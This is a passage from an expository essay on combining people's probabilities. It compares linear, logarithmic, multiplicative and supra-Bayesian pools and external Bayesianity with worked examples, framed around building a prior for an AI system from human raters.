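Dietrich and List say eventwise independence reflects a democratic idea, that a group's opinion on an issue should depend on its members' opinions on that issue. They find this less convincing for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where it seems more natural to look at people's opinions on each part. But the theorem needs these combinations. A companion paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, shows that with a more limited set of events, the two requirements may still force the same function to be used for every event, but that function need not be an average.

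### One weight per person

People are rarely equally good judges of everything. Suppose A knows a lot about contaminated surfaces and B about airborne particles. It seems sensible to give A a weight of 0.9 on surfaces and B a weight of 0.9 on air, with equal weights on droplets. The pooled probabilities would then be

- surfaces: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725
- droplets: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15
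- air: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.725

These add up to 1.6. Dividing each by 1.6 makes them sum to one, but it lowers the figure for droplets to 0.094, although A and B both said 0.15. That figure would also depend on what they think about surfaces and air, which eventwise independence rules out.

This is a limitation for a prior over long texts. A text might discuss both dog breeds and infections, and a linear pool has to give a dog breeder the same weight on both. One could pool the two subjects separately, with different weights, and multiply the results. But multiplying treats the subjects as unrelated, and the probability of a claim that involves both would no longer be an average of people's probabilities for that claim.

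### Unrelated questions become related

Averaging can also create a connection between two things that everyone considers unrelated. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, Bill gives a biased coin a 0.25 probability of landing heads and today a 0.70 probability of rain. Sue gives heads 0.60 and rain 0.40. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability of heads and rain together.

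| | Heads, rain | Heads, dry | Tails, rain | Tails, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| Sue | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Average of the two | 0.2075 | 0.2175 | 0.3425 | 0.2325 |
| What independence would require | 0.23375 | 0.19125 | 0.31625 | 0.25875 |

The last row multiplies the pooled probability of heads (0.425) or tails by the pooled probability of rain (0.55) or no rain. It doesn't match the row above, so the pool treats the coin as evidence about the weather. Someone who adopted the pooled opinion and then saw heads would lower the probability of rain from 0.55 to 0.49. Sue gave heads a higher probability than Bill did, so seeing heads raises her share of the pool from 50% to 71%, and she thinks rain is less likely than Bill does. That might be reasonable if being right about the coin showed good judgement in general, but a single toss is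 poor evidence of that.

With two people, such a connection always appears unless one of them has all the weight or they agree on the probability of at least one of the two events. In a prior covering thousands of subjects, evidence about one subject would slightly shift the probabilities on many others.

Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious practical flaw, because Bill and Sue can end up with a guaranteed loss. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination, and each bet pays $1,000 if it wins. Bill and Sue price two of the bets by the averages and two by the independence row, and collect $947.50 in all. Exactly one bet will win, so they pay out $1,000 and lose $52.50. But they lose only because the two sets of prices are incompatible, and if they had used the averages throughout, they would have collected $1,000 and broken even. So a group can't adopt the linear pool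 and also keep insisting that the coin and the weather are independent.

Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should preserve every judgement of independence. They would protect judgements that reflect how causes work, as the one about the coin and the weather presumably does, but not accidental ones. Switching to the logarithmic pool, another common rule, doesn't fully solve the problem either. It would keep the coin and the weather independent here, but it can fail to preserve independence when the events cover several finer possibilities.

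### Why averages are too cautious

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Averaging the probabilities of two calibrated forecasters does not, in general, produce calibrated probabilities.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the clue, and each is perfectly calibrated. Both clues point to the event in 64% of the cases where it happens and in only 4% of the cases where it doesn't, so the event happens in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the cases where both forecasters say 0.8. Their average is still 0.8, because an average can't exceed the higher of the two forecasts.

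Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the general result that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. Such an average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are less decisive than they could be. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used a statistical model to show that how far to push an average towards 0 or 1 depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If both forecasters in the example had seen the same clue, 0.8 would have been right.

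Something similar happens with quantities, where disagreement makes the pool wider even if each expert's curve was already wide enough. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) gives the variance of a linear pool as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose two experts expect outbreaks of 20 and 40 cases, each with a standard deviation of 10. The pool has a mean of 30 and a variance of 100 + 100, so its standard deviation is about 14.

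This extra width can be useful when experts are overconfident, for example if their 95% ranges contain the truth only 65% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that it helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice, since many of the forecasts people combine are too narrow. But the added width and the original narrowness don't necessarily cancel out. The average of the 15 language models in Douven's test was still overconfident.

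Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the probabilities and then pass the result through the cumulative beta distribution function, which has two parameters. When both parameters are 1, the average does not change. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that when the parameters are equal and larger than 1, averages above 0.5 rise and those below 0.5 fall. In the example with the two clues, setting both parameters to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.942, almost exactly the right answer, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

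Someone has to estimate those parameters from past forecasts with known outcomes, and the right values may change over time. Wu and Griffin therefore update the correction as new outcomes arrive. They tested this on nine exchange rates and on US inflation, and it generally improved calibration. Accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. Correcting a pool that is already nearly calibrated gains little, and a correction of the wrong shape can make the pool worse. Plain averages remain more common, at least in weather forecasting, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

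A learned human prior would be harder to correct, because past forecasts could supply outcomes for some questions but not for hypotheses that nobody can check. The method also works better for yes-or-no events and quantities on a scale than for a list of rival explanations. For example, applying the curve with both parameters at 3 separately to the pooled probabilities of the three routes of infection gives 0.361, 0.027 and 0.361, which add up to 0.75 rather than 1.

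### Minorities and split opinion

The linear pool gives a hypothesis at least any one person's weight times that person's probability for it. If one of 100 equally weighted raters gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the other 99 give it zero, the pool gives it 0.008. Christiano's objective adds up logarithms, so the hypothesis scores log 100, or about 4.6, lower than it would under the lone rater's own prior. Evidence that is a hundred times as probable under this hypothesis as under its rivals would make up the difference. Without the lone rater, the pool would give the hypothesis zero, and no evidence could raise that, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

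When people divide into camps, the pool has a peak for each camp. A and B's average has one peak at surfaces and another at air, with droplets in between at 0.15. This helps when the camps hold rival theories, one of them is probably right, and more data will arrive. After the report about the diners, the pooled prior updates to 0.096 for surfaces, 0.136 for droplets and 0.768 for air, so a single report is enough to favour air strongly. A compromise prior concentrated on droplets would have favoured a hypothesis that neither A nor B found likely.

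Two peaks are less appropriate when people are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If two surveyors measure the length of a field and get 98 and 102 metres, the true length may well be near 100, so a prior with a dip there would summarize their measurements poorly.

The linear pool preserves mistakes as well as minority views. Suppose 99 raters give a strange hypothesis a probability of one in a million, and one rater says one in a hundred, perhaps because the two numbers feel much the same. The average is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times what nearly everyone said. When probabilities are very small, the highest answer largely determines the average, so it matters more that such probabilities are hard to elicit.

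### Fair representation or accurate belief

Dietrich and List defend linear pooling only on grounds of fairness, because its two requirements concern how a group's opinion should depend on its members' opinions, not on what the members know. Rules that handle evidence well typically violate one of these requirements, eventwise independence. The linear pool generally gives a different result when people update on evidence before pooling than when the pooled opinion is updated afterward, unless the weights change with the evidence.

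Elkin and Pettigrew offer several replies defending the linear pool. One is that, under the usual measures of accuracy, if a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. No such alternative exists for a weighted average. For instance, the logarithmic pool of A's and B's priors is (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). A expects it to have a Brier score, summed over the three routes, of 0.639, against 0.616 for the linear pool (lower is better). B expects the same scores, so both would prefer the linear pool.

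The logarithmic pool can also reverse a decision that everyone agrees on. Suppose a hospital can spend $20,000 on screens that save $100,000 if droplets are the main route and nothing otherwise. A and B both put the expected saving at $15,000, so both would refuse. With the logarithmic pool, the expected saving is about $27,000, so the hospital would buy screens that neither of them wants. If everyone has the same aims, the linear pool never reverses a unanimous preference, and Mongin proved in 1995 that no other rule giving a single set of probabilities can guarantee this.

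These are good reasons for people to accept the average as a statement of what they believe now, but weaker reasons for somebody who wants to know the truth. In the example with two clues, both forecasters say 0.8 and expect it to be the most accurate figure, but only because neither has seen the other's clue. Elkin and Pettigrew limit the argument about expected accuracy to cases where the members need to be able to endorse the group's opinion.

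Another of Elkin and Pettigrew's arguments does concern the truth. Suppose three people at a fair guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their average guess, 95.7, has a squared error of 21.8, while their individual squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. Whenever people disagree, the squared error of their equal-weight average is smaller than the average of their individual squared errors, and Elkin and Pettigrew show that no other way of combining the guesses guarantees this. The same holds for probabilities. The guarantee is weak, though, because two of the three people at the fair still did better than the average guess.

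For a local official who knows nothing about housing, averaging two experts' probabilities is safer than picking one expert at random. But if the official would trust either expert alone and thinks they might disagree, no consistent set of prior beliefs would lead the official always to adopt the average after hearing both. Zhang has shown that many other pooling rules have the same problem.

The last of these defences is that a group's opinion should be as close as possible to its members' opinions, so that nobody can object that it departs from them more than necessary. If closeness means the smallest total squared difference, this principle leads to the equal-weight linear pool. But it leads to the logarithmic pool if we measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, which uses the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities.

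## Averaging logarithms: the logarithmic pool and external Bayesianity

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of people's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. This amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean. With weights that sum to one, the pooled probability of a hypothesis h is

P(h) = c × P₁(h)^w₁ × P₂(h)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(h)^wₙ

where c is whatever number makes the results sum to one. With two people and equal weights, each geometric mean is the square root of the product of their probabilities.

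| Hypothesis | A | B | Geometric mean | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.364 | 0.425 |
| Droplets | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.273 | 0.150 |
| Air | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.364 | 0.425 |

The geometric means add up to only 0.55, so c is about 1.82. Droplets end up at 0.273, although A and B both gave them 0.15. A geometric mean equals the ordinary mean when the numbers are equal and falls further below it the more they differ. A and B disagree by a factor of 16 about surfaces and about air, so each of those has a geometric mean of 0.20, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.425. The geometric mean for droplets is still 0.15, and multiplying by c then raises all three by the same factor.

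The rule seems less strange when expressed in odds. A's odds of air against droplets are 1:3 and B's are 16:3. Their geometric mean is 4:3, which is the ratio of the pool's probabilities, 0.364 to 0.273. Nobody's opinion about surfaces affects that ratio, so removing surfaces from the list would leave it unchanged. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, considers this an essential property of the rule.

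Still, the pool favours whatever nobody strongly rejects. That is attractive in a compromise, but neither A nor B has given any reason to put the probability of droplets above 0.15.

### Disagreement about details

Removing a hypothesis doesn't change the ratios between the remaining ones, but splitting a hypothesis can change its total probability relative to the others. That is why "no rain" gained probability in Elkin and Pettigrew's weather example once heavy and light rain became separate options. Suppose A and B split droplets into those from coughing and those from speech, with A assigning them 0.12 and 0.03 and B assigning them 0.03 and 0.12. Each part has a geometric mean of 0.06, so the total for droplets is 0.12 before rescaling instead of 0.15, and 0.231 afterwards instead of 0.273. The total would have stayed the same if A and B had split droplets in the same proportions, and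 disagreement about the proportions can only lower it before rescaling.

The effect can change probabilities on which everybody agrees. Suppose two people think that two coins are fair and independent, and that a bell may ring after the tosses. One thinks the bell has a 0.9 chance of ringing if both coins land heads, and the other says 0.1. They agree about the bell in all other cases. If the pool covers every combination of coins and bell, the probability of two heads falls from 1/4 to 1/6 because of the disagreement about the bell. The coins also stop being independent. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that this generally happens when two unrelated causes influence the same event. The logarithmic pool does preserve some other patterns of independence, including the independence of two events when it covers only those two.

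A prior over texts divides hypotheses about as finely as language allows. Suppose everyone gives the droplets and surfaces theories equal total probability, but people believe different versions of the droplets theory and agree on one version of the surfaces theory. The logarithmic pool will then favour surfaces. To use it, somebody would have to decide how much detail counts as a difference between hypotheses, which the linear pool doesn't require.

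### One zero is a veto

Suppose A becomes certain that air plays no part, gives it zero and moves its 0.05 to surfaces. The pooled probabilities become 0.579 for surfaces, 0.421 for droplets and zero for air. B's 0.80 for air no longer has any effect, and no report about diners can raise the pooled probability of air above zero. If every hypothesis gets a zero from at least one person, all the geometric means are zero and cannot be rescaled to sum to one. For this reason, Dietrich and List define the pool only for people who give every possible world a positive probability.

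A veto makes sense if a zero means someone has seen evidence that rules the hypothesis out. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who share a prior about two tosses of a coin. One then sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. Each can rule out two of the four sequences, and only heads-then-tails fits both observations. The logarithmic pool correctly gives it a probability of one. The linear pool gives it 1/3, and also gives 1/3 to each of two sequences that one of the people has ruled out.

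Untrained raters will rarely mean this when they enter a zero. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted raters give a hypothesis 0.5 and the last gives it one in a million. The geometric mean is still about 0.44. If the last rater enters 0 instead, the geometric mean is 0. A designer could replace zeros with some small number, but with only two people the choice of number matters a lot. Replacing one person's zero with one in a thousand gives a geometric mean a thousand times higher than replacing it with one in a billion.

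When the group is large and every probability is positive, the logarithmic pool has the opposite weakness to the linear pool, because one high estimate barely moves it even if that estimate is right. If 99 raters say one in a million and one says one in a hundred, the geometric mean is about 1.1 in a million, so a single careless answer does little harm. But if the lone rater says 0.8 and is right, the geometric mean is still only about 1.15 in a million, whereas the linear pool would give about 0.008.

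### Pooling first or updating first

Suppose everyone in a group learns the same thing. They can each update their prior and then pool the results, or pool their priors and then update the pool. External Bayesianity requires both orders to give the same answer. *Externally Bayesian Groups*, Madansky's 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proposed it as an axiom of group rationality, under which a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

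The report about the diners had likelihoods of 0.1 for surfaces, 0.4 for droplets and 0.8 for air. It gives these results:

| Rule and order | Surfaces | Droplets | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, pooling first | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| Logarithmic pool, updating first | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| Linear pool, pooling first | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.768 |
| Linear pool, updating first | 0.226 | 0.209 | 0.565 |

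The logarithmic pool gives 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3 in either order. The proof is short. Let L(h) be the likelihood of the evidence under h. After updating, person i gives h a probability of Pᵢ(h)L(h)/kᵢ, where kᵢ is the probability person i gave to the evidence beforehand. Raising these to the powers wᵢ and multiplying them gives

P₁(h)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(h)^wₙ × L(h)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) ÷ (k₁^w₁ × … × kₙ^wₙ)

Because the weights sum to one, the likelihood appears exactly once. The divisor is the same for every hypothesis, so rescaling removes it. The result is the pooled prior times the likelihood, just as if we had pooled the priors first and then updated.

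If the weights summed to two, the likelihood would appear squared. With a weight of one for each of A and B, air ends up at 0.711 when they pool first and 0.865 when they update first. Elkin and Pettigrew say that such rules satisfy external Bayesianity whatever the weights sum to, which is true for the kind of evidence in their definition but not for graded evidence like the report. Their kind of evidence only rules some possibilities out, so its likelihoods are all zero or one, and squaring changes neither.

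External Bayesianity is easy to see for Beta distributions, because the logarithmic pool averages their parameters. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four experts' priors on how likely a unit is to survive. Nine of ten trials are successes, so each expert adds 9 to the first parameter and 1 to the second. Adding these numbers before averaging gives the same result as adding them afterwards. With equal weights, the pooled parameters go from about 8.0 and 0.9 to 17.0 and 1.9.

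Even with equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives more influence to more confident experts. Here the experts' best guesses average 0.84, but the pooled prior has a mean of 0.90, because the first expert's distribution represents about as much data as the other three combined.

### What an inconsistent order costs

If the order matters, somebody can exploit it. With the linear pool, a person who wanted the group to favour air would hold back the report until the group had pooled its opinions, which would give air a probability of 0.768 instead of 0.565. A person who favoured surfaces would release it before pooling. Dietrich and List point out that the motive need not be bad, since the person may think one result is better. Elkin and Pettigrew add that if a company's liability depends on how probable its board thought an injury was, it shouldn't also depend on which order an investigator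 happened to use.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how a group that averages its members' probabilities can lose money. A company's board consists of two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these. Both treat the two outcomes as independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Each bloc puts the chance of that at 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,600, so the board buys it. After the anvil factory fails, the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs' probabilities of that average 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the board buys again. It has now paid $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had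 succeeded, the broker would have offered the second bet on the balloon factory succeeding instead, and the board would have lost the same $1,000.

The loss comes from asking the members for their opinions again. If the board had kept its original averaged prior and updated it on the failure of the anvils, it would have put the chance of the balloons failing at 4/9, valued the second bet at about $16,400, and refused it. An AI system that pools its raters' beliefs once and updates the result therefore avoids this kind of loss, even with a linear pool, but one that polls its raters again after each new batch of data can still incur it.

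The logarithmic pool avoids the trap in a different way. It gives all four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The first bet is then worth only $18,500, so the board refuses it, even though every member thinks it is a good buy.

Overruling people who agree is a serious drawback, but Russell and colleagues prove that even-handed groups can't avoid it unless the result depends on whether they pool or update first. Suppose one person gives three hypotheses probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A rule that preserves every unanimous probability gives the third hypothesis 2/7. If it also treats people alike and hypotheses alike, it must split the rest equally between the first two, giving them 5/14 each. Now everyone learns that the first hypothesis is false. One person's probabilities for the other two become 2/3 and 1/3, and the other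 person's become 1/3 and 2/3. Pooling these even-handedly gives 1/2 and 1/2, but updating the earlier pool gives 5/9 and 4/9.

### Letting the weights follow the evidence

The linear pool can give the same answer whether pooling comes before or after updating, if its weights change. In 1968 Raiffa worked out that each person's weight has to be multiplied by the probability that person gave to the evidence, and then rescaled. Before the report, A gave it a probability of 0.18 and B gave it 0.705 (the sums of their prior-times-likelihood products), so equal weights become about 0.20 and 0.80. Averaging the updated opinions with these weights gives 0.096, 0.136 and 0.768, the same result as pooling first.

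The formula also makes a theorem of Madansky's easy to understand. With fixed weights, pooling linearly before updating on the evidence gives an event the same probability as pooling afterwards only if one person has all the weight, everyone gave the evidence the same probability, or everyone agrees about the event once they have the evidence. In all other cases, the weights would have to change for the two probabilities to match.

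Elkin and Pettigrew think the weights should change in response to evidence. They imagine Daniel and Fang, who are equally expert, at a horse race. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar did win. Daniel now has the better track record, so it seems natural to trust Daniel more about today's race. On this view, external Bayesianity is mistaken in requiring the weights to stay the same.

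This argument is persuasive for horse races, where yesterday's forecast and today's draw on the same skill. But the shift in weights applies to everything the two people believe. The same effect let a single coin toss change the pooled probability of rain in Elkin and Pettigrew's example of Bill and Sue, where it looked like a defect. The logarithmic pool has the opposite problem, because its weights stay the same however badly someone's predictions turn out, unless somebody deliberately changes them.

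### What the axiom assumes

Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* assumes that the members of a group share a common likelihood, and so does everything above. Suppose instead that A suspects the diners shared serving spoons, and so gives the report a likelihood of 0.8 under surfaces, while B gives it 0.1. Updating first and then taking the logarithmic pool gives surfaces 0.205, droplets 0.217 and air 0.579. Pooling first gives the same answer only if the group then updates on the geometric mean of the members' likelihoods, which is 0.283 for surfaces.

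That number isn't a proper likelihood. Under the surfaces hypothesis, A gives the absence of such a report a probability of 0.2 and B gives it 0.9, and the geometric mean is 0.424. The two pooled figures add up to 0.71 instead of one. The shortfall counts against surfaces only because A and B disagree about what it predicts. In Christiano's scheme people supply the likelihoods too, so this penalty would apply repeatedly to hypotheses whose consequences are disputed.

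The axiom also concerns evidence that everybody has, and is no help with what each person learned alone. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people with the same prior about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The logarithmic pool of their updated opinions is what either would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion is right, but the pool reflects only 100 tosses' worth of evidence, while the multiplicative pool would reflect all 200. Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out in *Jeffrey Pooling* that external Bayesianity does not make the order in which one consults people irrelevant. If a group adds members one at a time and gives each newcomer half the weight, the third person counts as much as the first two together.

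*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that have external Bayesianity, and finds that the logarithmic pool follows only under further conditions. Roche gives one such condition: apart from rescaling, the pooled probability of an outcome must depend only on people's probabilities for that same outcome. Some AI papers treat external Bayesianity as proof that the logarithmic pool is the only sensible choice, but their claims are not quite right. Huang writes that Genest and colleagues showed it to be the only rule with the property, and Pennock and Wellman write that the property and unanimity together single it out.

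Dietrich and List explain how other rules can also satisfy the axiom and preserve unanimity. The weights may depend on people's opinions, as long as updating everyone on the same evidence can't change the weights. B's odds of air against surfaces are 256 times A's both before and after the report, and shared evidence will never alter that factor. So a rule could use equal weights when the factor is below 100 and unequal weights when it is above, and still meet both requirements. Nobody would want this rule, but Dietrich and List don't find the technical conditions that exclude such rules compelling in their own right.

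Roche describes another family, in which a person's weight can differ between hypotheses, unlike in the linear pool. It compares every hypothesis with a fixed reference. With droplets as the reference, A can have a weight of 0.9 on surfaces and B a weight of 0.9 on air. The result is 0.445, 0.110 and 0.445, which sums to one and doesn't depend on when people update, but it depends heavily on the reference. If surfaces are the reference instead, with equal weights on droplets and B's weight on air still 0.9, the result for air rises to 0.84.

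### A prior that will meet a billion examples

People can state a prior, but with a dataset as large as Christiano has in mind, they can't each update on a billion examples and report back, so the system has to pool their priors first and then do the updating itself. External Bayesianity guarantees, though nobody could check it directly, that the system reaches the same conclusions people would have reached by each updating on all the data, interpreting it in the same way, and then pooling.

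The logarithmic pool also suits the search for a text Z. Christiano's objective adds the logarithm of the prior to the logarithms of the forecasts, so with a logarithmic pool, the group's objective is the weighted average of the members' objectives, plus a constant that doesn't affect the search. This avoids computing c, which would require summing over every possible text. In the infection example, A's and B's scores average −3.9 for surfaces, −2.8 for droplets and −1.8 for air, so the search returns air.

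The order of pooling and updating matters less as people gather more data that bear directly on a question, but it remains a problem for questions the data don't settle. After four independent reports like the one about the diners, the linear pool gives air a probability of 0.98 when people pool first and 0.91 when they update first, a much smaller gap than after one report.

Suppose the data settle 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and A gave each right answer a probability of 0.79 while B gave it 0.80. B's prior probability for the whole set of right answers is then about 290,000 times A's, so a system that started from an equal-weight linear pool now gives B practically all the weight. If A assigns 0.1 and B assigns 0.9 on a further question that the data don't bear on, the system will assign about 0.9. An equal-weight logarithmic pool will assign 0.5, as it would have at the start,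 provided A and B both consider that question unrelated to the others. B's one-point lead may well be evidence of slightly better judgement, but it is a poor reason to ignore A on questions that nobody can check.

In practice some raters will already have seen part of the data. If the people who have read a report hold a share s of the total weight in a logarithmic pool, the pooled prior already contains the report's likelihood raised to the power s, and the system's own update brings the total power to 1 + s. If B had read the report about the diners before stating a prior and A had not, the report would count one and a half times, and the final probability of air would be 0.76 instead of 0.67. The system could correct this by raising the likelihood to the power 1 − s when it updates, but somebody would first have to find out which raters had read the report.

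## Treating each person's belief as evidence: the supra-Bayesian approach

In the supra-Bayesian approach, the person or group combining the beliefs, perhaps a health official or the designers of an AI system, treats each stated belief as data, much like a reading from an instrument. The combiner starts with a prior, judges how likely each report would be under each hypothesis, and applies Bayes' rule. This requires an account of how people arrived at their probabilities, which linear and logarithmic pools don't use.

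### An opinion as a measurement

Morris introduced this idea in 1974 and extended it in 1977. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) explains that Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment, since nobody knows the result beforehand. An expert who reports a probability of 0.8 is summarizing what they know, but the combiner treats the report as an observation, and its value as evidence depends on when this expert tends to say 0.8.

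Let q be the expert's report about an event X. The combiner's new probability is

P(X | q) = P(q | X) P(X) ÷ [P(q | X) P(X) + P(q | not X) P(not X)]

P(q | X) is the hard part to estimate. The combiner imagines that an honest clairvoyant has said X is true, then judges how probable the expert's report would be.

Suppose a health official gives airborne spread a probability of 0.3 and then hears that B gives it 0.8. B has studied airborne particles for twenty years, which might make B well informed or might make B see airborne particles everywhere. The official's conclusion depends on which it is. (The numbers are invented.)

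| What the official thinks of B | Chance of this report if air is right | Chance of this report if air is wrong | Official's new probability for air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says this about every infection | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Knows the subject but leans towards air | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Rarely says this without good reason | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

In the last row, the official ends up more confident than B, which no average of 0.3 and 0.8 could produce. Lindley called an expert "probability calibrated" if the combiner adopts the expert's figure on hearing it, but the combiner may also arrive at a different figure. French warned about the perfect yes-man, who repeats the combiner's own opinion. A combiner who doesn't notice this will become more confident without having learned anything new.

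The approach also works with one person's answers. Mikkola and colleagues describe methods in which an analyst treats an expert's answers as noisy measurements of a belief. If two answers are inconsistent, the analyst can attribute the inconsistency to measurement error, and no one has to resolve it.

### Independent evidence and the multiplicative pool

The calculation becomes simple if people start from the same prior p(h) and then each see evidence that nobody else has. Suppose also that these pieces of evidence are independent once we fix which hypothesis is true. Person i's probability for h is then proportional to p(h) times the likelihood of that person's evidence, so the combiner can recover the likelihood, up to a constant, by dividing the person's probability by p(h). Multiplying the prior by all the recovered likelihoods gives

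P(h) = c × p(h) × [P₁(h) ÷ p(h)] × … × [Pₙ(h) ÷ p(h)] = c × P₁(h) × … × Pₙ(h) ÷ p(h)ⁿ⁻¹

where c again makes the results sum to one. This is the multiplicative pool. The n opinions contain the shared prior n times, and dividing by it n − 1 times leaves it in once. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, show that under these assumptions the combiner loses nothing by seeing only the opinions. The result is what someone would believe after examining everybody's evidence directly.

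If A and B started from a uniform prior over the three routes of infection, the division has no effect. The products of their probabilities are 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.390 for surfaces, 0.220 for droplets and 0.390 for air. The logarithmic pool gave droplets 0.273, which is only modestly different because A's and B's evidence largely cancels out.

The result depends heavily on the shared prior. Suppose that A and B both began at 0.5 for surfaces, 0.4 for droplets and 0.1 for air. A needed only weak evidence to move from 0.5 to 0.80 for surfaces, while B needed strong evidence to move from 0.1 to 0.80 for air. The pool is now 0.149 for surfaces, 0.105 for droplets and 0.746 for air, although A and B report the same probabilities as before. Someone who knows only what people believe now, and not where they started, cannot tell which of these pools is right.

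Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that meet a requirement they call individualwise Bayesianity, provided everyone gives every possibility a positive probability. Under this requirement, if one person learns something, the result must be the same whether that person updates before the pooling or shares the information afterwards so that the group can update its pooled opinion. External Bayesianity concerns information that everyone receives.

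The proof starts with everyone holding uniform probabilities, which pool to some result P₀. A person with uniform probabilities who sees evidence with likelihoods proportional to P₁ will end up believing P₁, whatever P₁ is. So, by the requirement, replacing the first person's uniform opinion with P₁ must multiply the pooled result by P₁. Doing the same for the others gives P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, rescaled. The requirement doesn't determine P₀, but if a group whose members have learned nothing should keep its shared prior p, then P₀ has to be proportional to 1 ÷ pⁿ⁻¹, as in the formula above.

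### When agreement justifies more confidence

A multiplicative pool doesn't preserve unanimity. Suppose two people share a prior of 0.5 for some event, and separate evidence raises each person's probability to 0.9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 81:1, a probability of 0.988. If both people had started at 0.1, each would have needed evidence nine times as strong to reach 0.9, and the pooled probability would be 0.999.

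Agreement can also justify less confidence than anyone expresses. If both people started at 0.99 and separate evidence against the claim brought each down to 0.9, the supra-Bayesian probability is only 0.45. A linear or logarithmic pool returns 0.9 in all these cases.

Even the multiplicative pool uses only people's probabilities, which sometimes reveal nothing about what they have seen. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives an example in which two people each see a separate random bit, either 0 or 1, and are asked whether the bits differ. One bit alone doesn't help answer this, so both people say 0.5, and any sensible pool will also give 0.5. But if they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer for certain. This is a reason to let people exchange evidence before asking for their probabilities.

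### Upco

Philosophers arrived at the same rule by asking what one person should do on learning another's opinion. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, proposed a family of rules that treat other people's probabilities as evidence. In the simplest, now known as "upco", a person multiplies their own odds by the odds the other person reports. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if a report of q is q/(1 − q) times as probable when the event will happen as when it won't. For instance, a report of 0.8 must be four times as probable when the event will happen as when it won't. Calibrated forecasters satisfy this condition for events with a base rate of one half.

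In Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling*, a reader gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and then reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. Upco multiplies the reader's odds of 2:3 by the columnist's odds of 4:1, which gives 8:3, or about 73%.

Their argument for upco concerns how a change of mind about the election should affect the reader's opinions on related matters. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, the reader keeps the same conditional probabilities, such as the chance of high turnout if the candidate wins, and uses them to recalculate everything else. If the reader consults two columnists on two related questions, the order shouldn't matter.

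With averaging, the order does matter. Suppose the reader also gives high turnout a 40% chance and thinks it very closely tied to the candidate's winning: 36% for both, 56% for neither, and 4% for each of the other combinations. One columnist gives the candidate 80%, and another gives high turnout 10%. If the reader averages with the first columnist, adjusts, and then averages with the second, the candidate ends up at 41%, compared with 54% in the other order. Upco gives 36% either way, because each columnist's odds multiply the probabilities of some combinations, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only standard rule with this property, and that no alternative can have it while also having four minimal properties that linear and logarithmic pooling share.

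This is a good reason to use upco when the columnists have separate evidence. It is a weaker reason when both have read the same opinion poll, because order-independence doesn't stop the reader from counting the poll twice.

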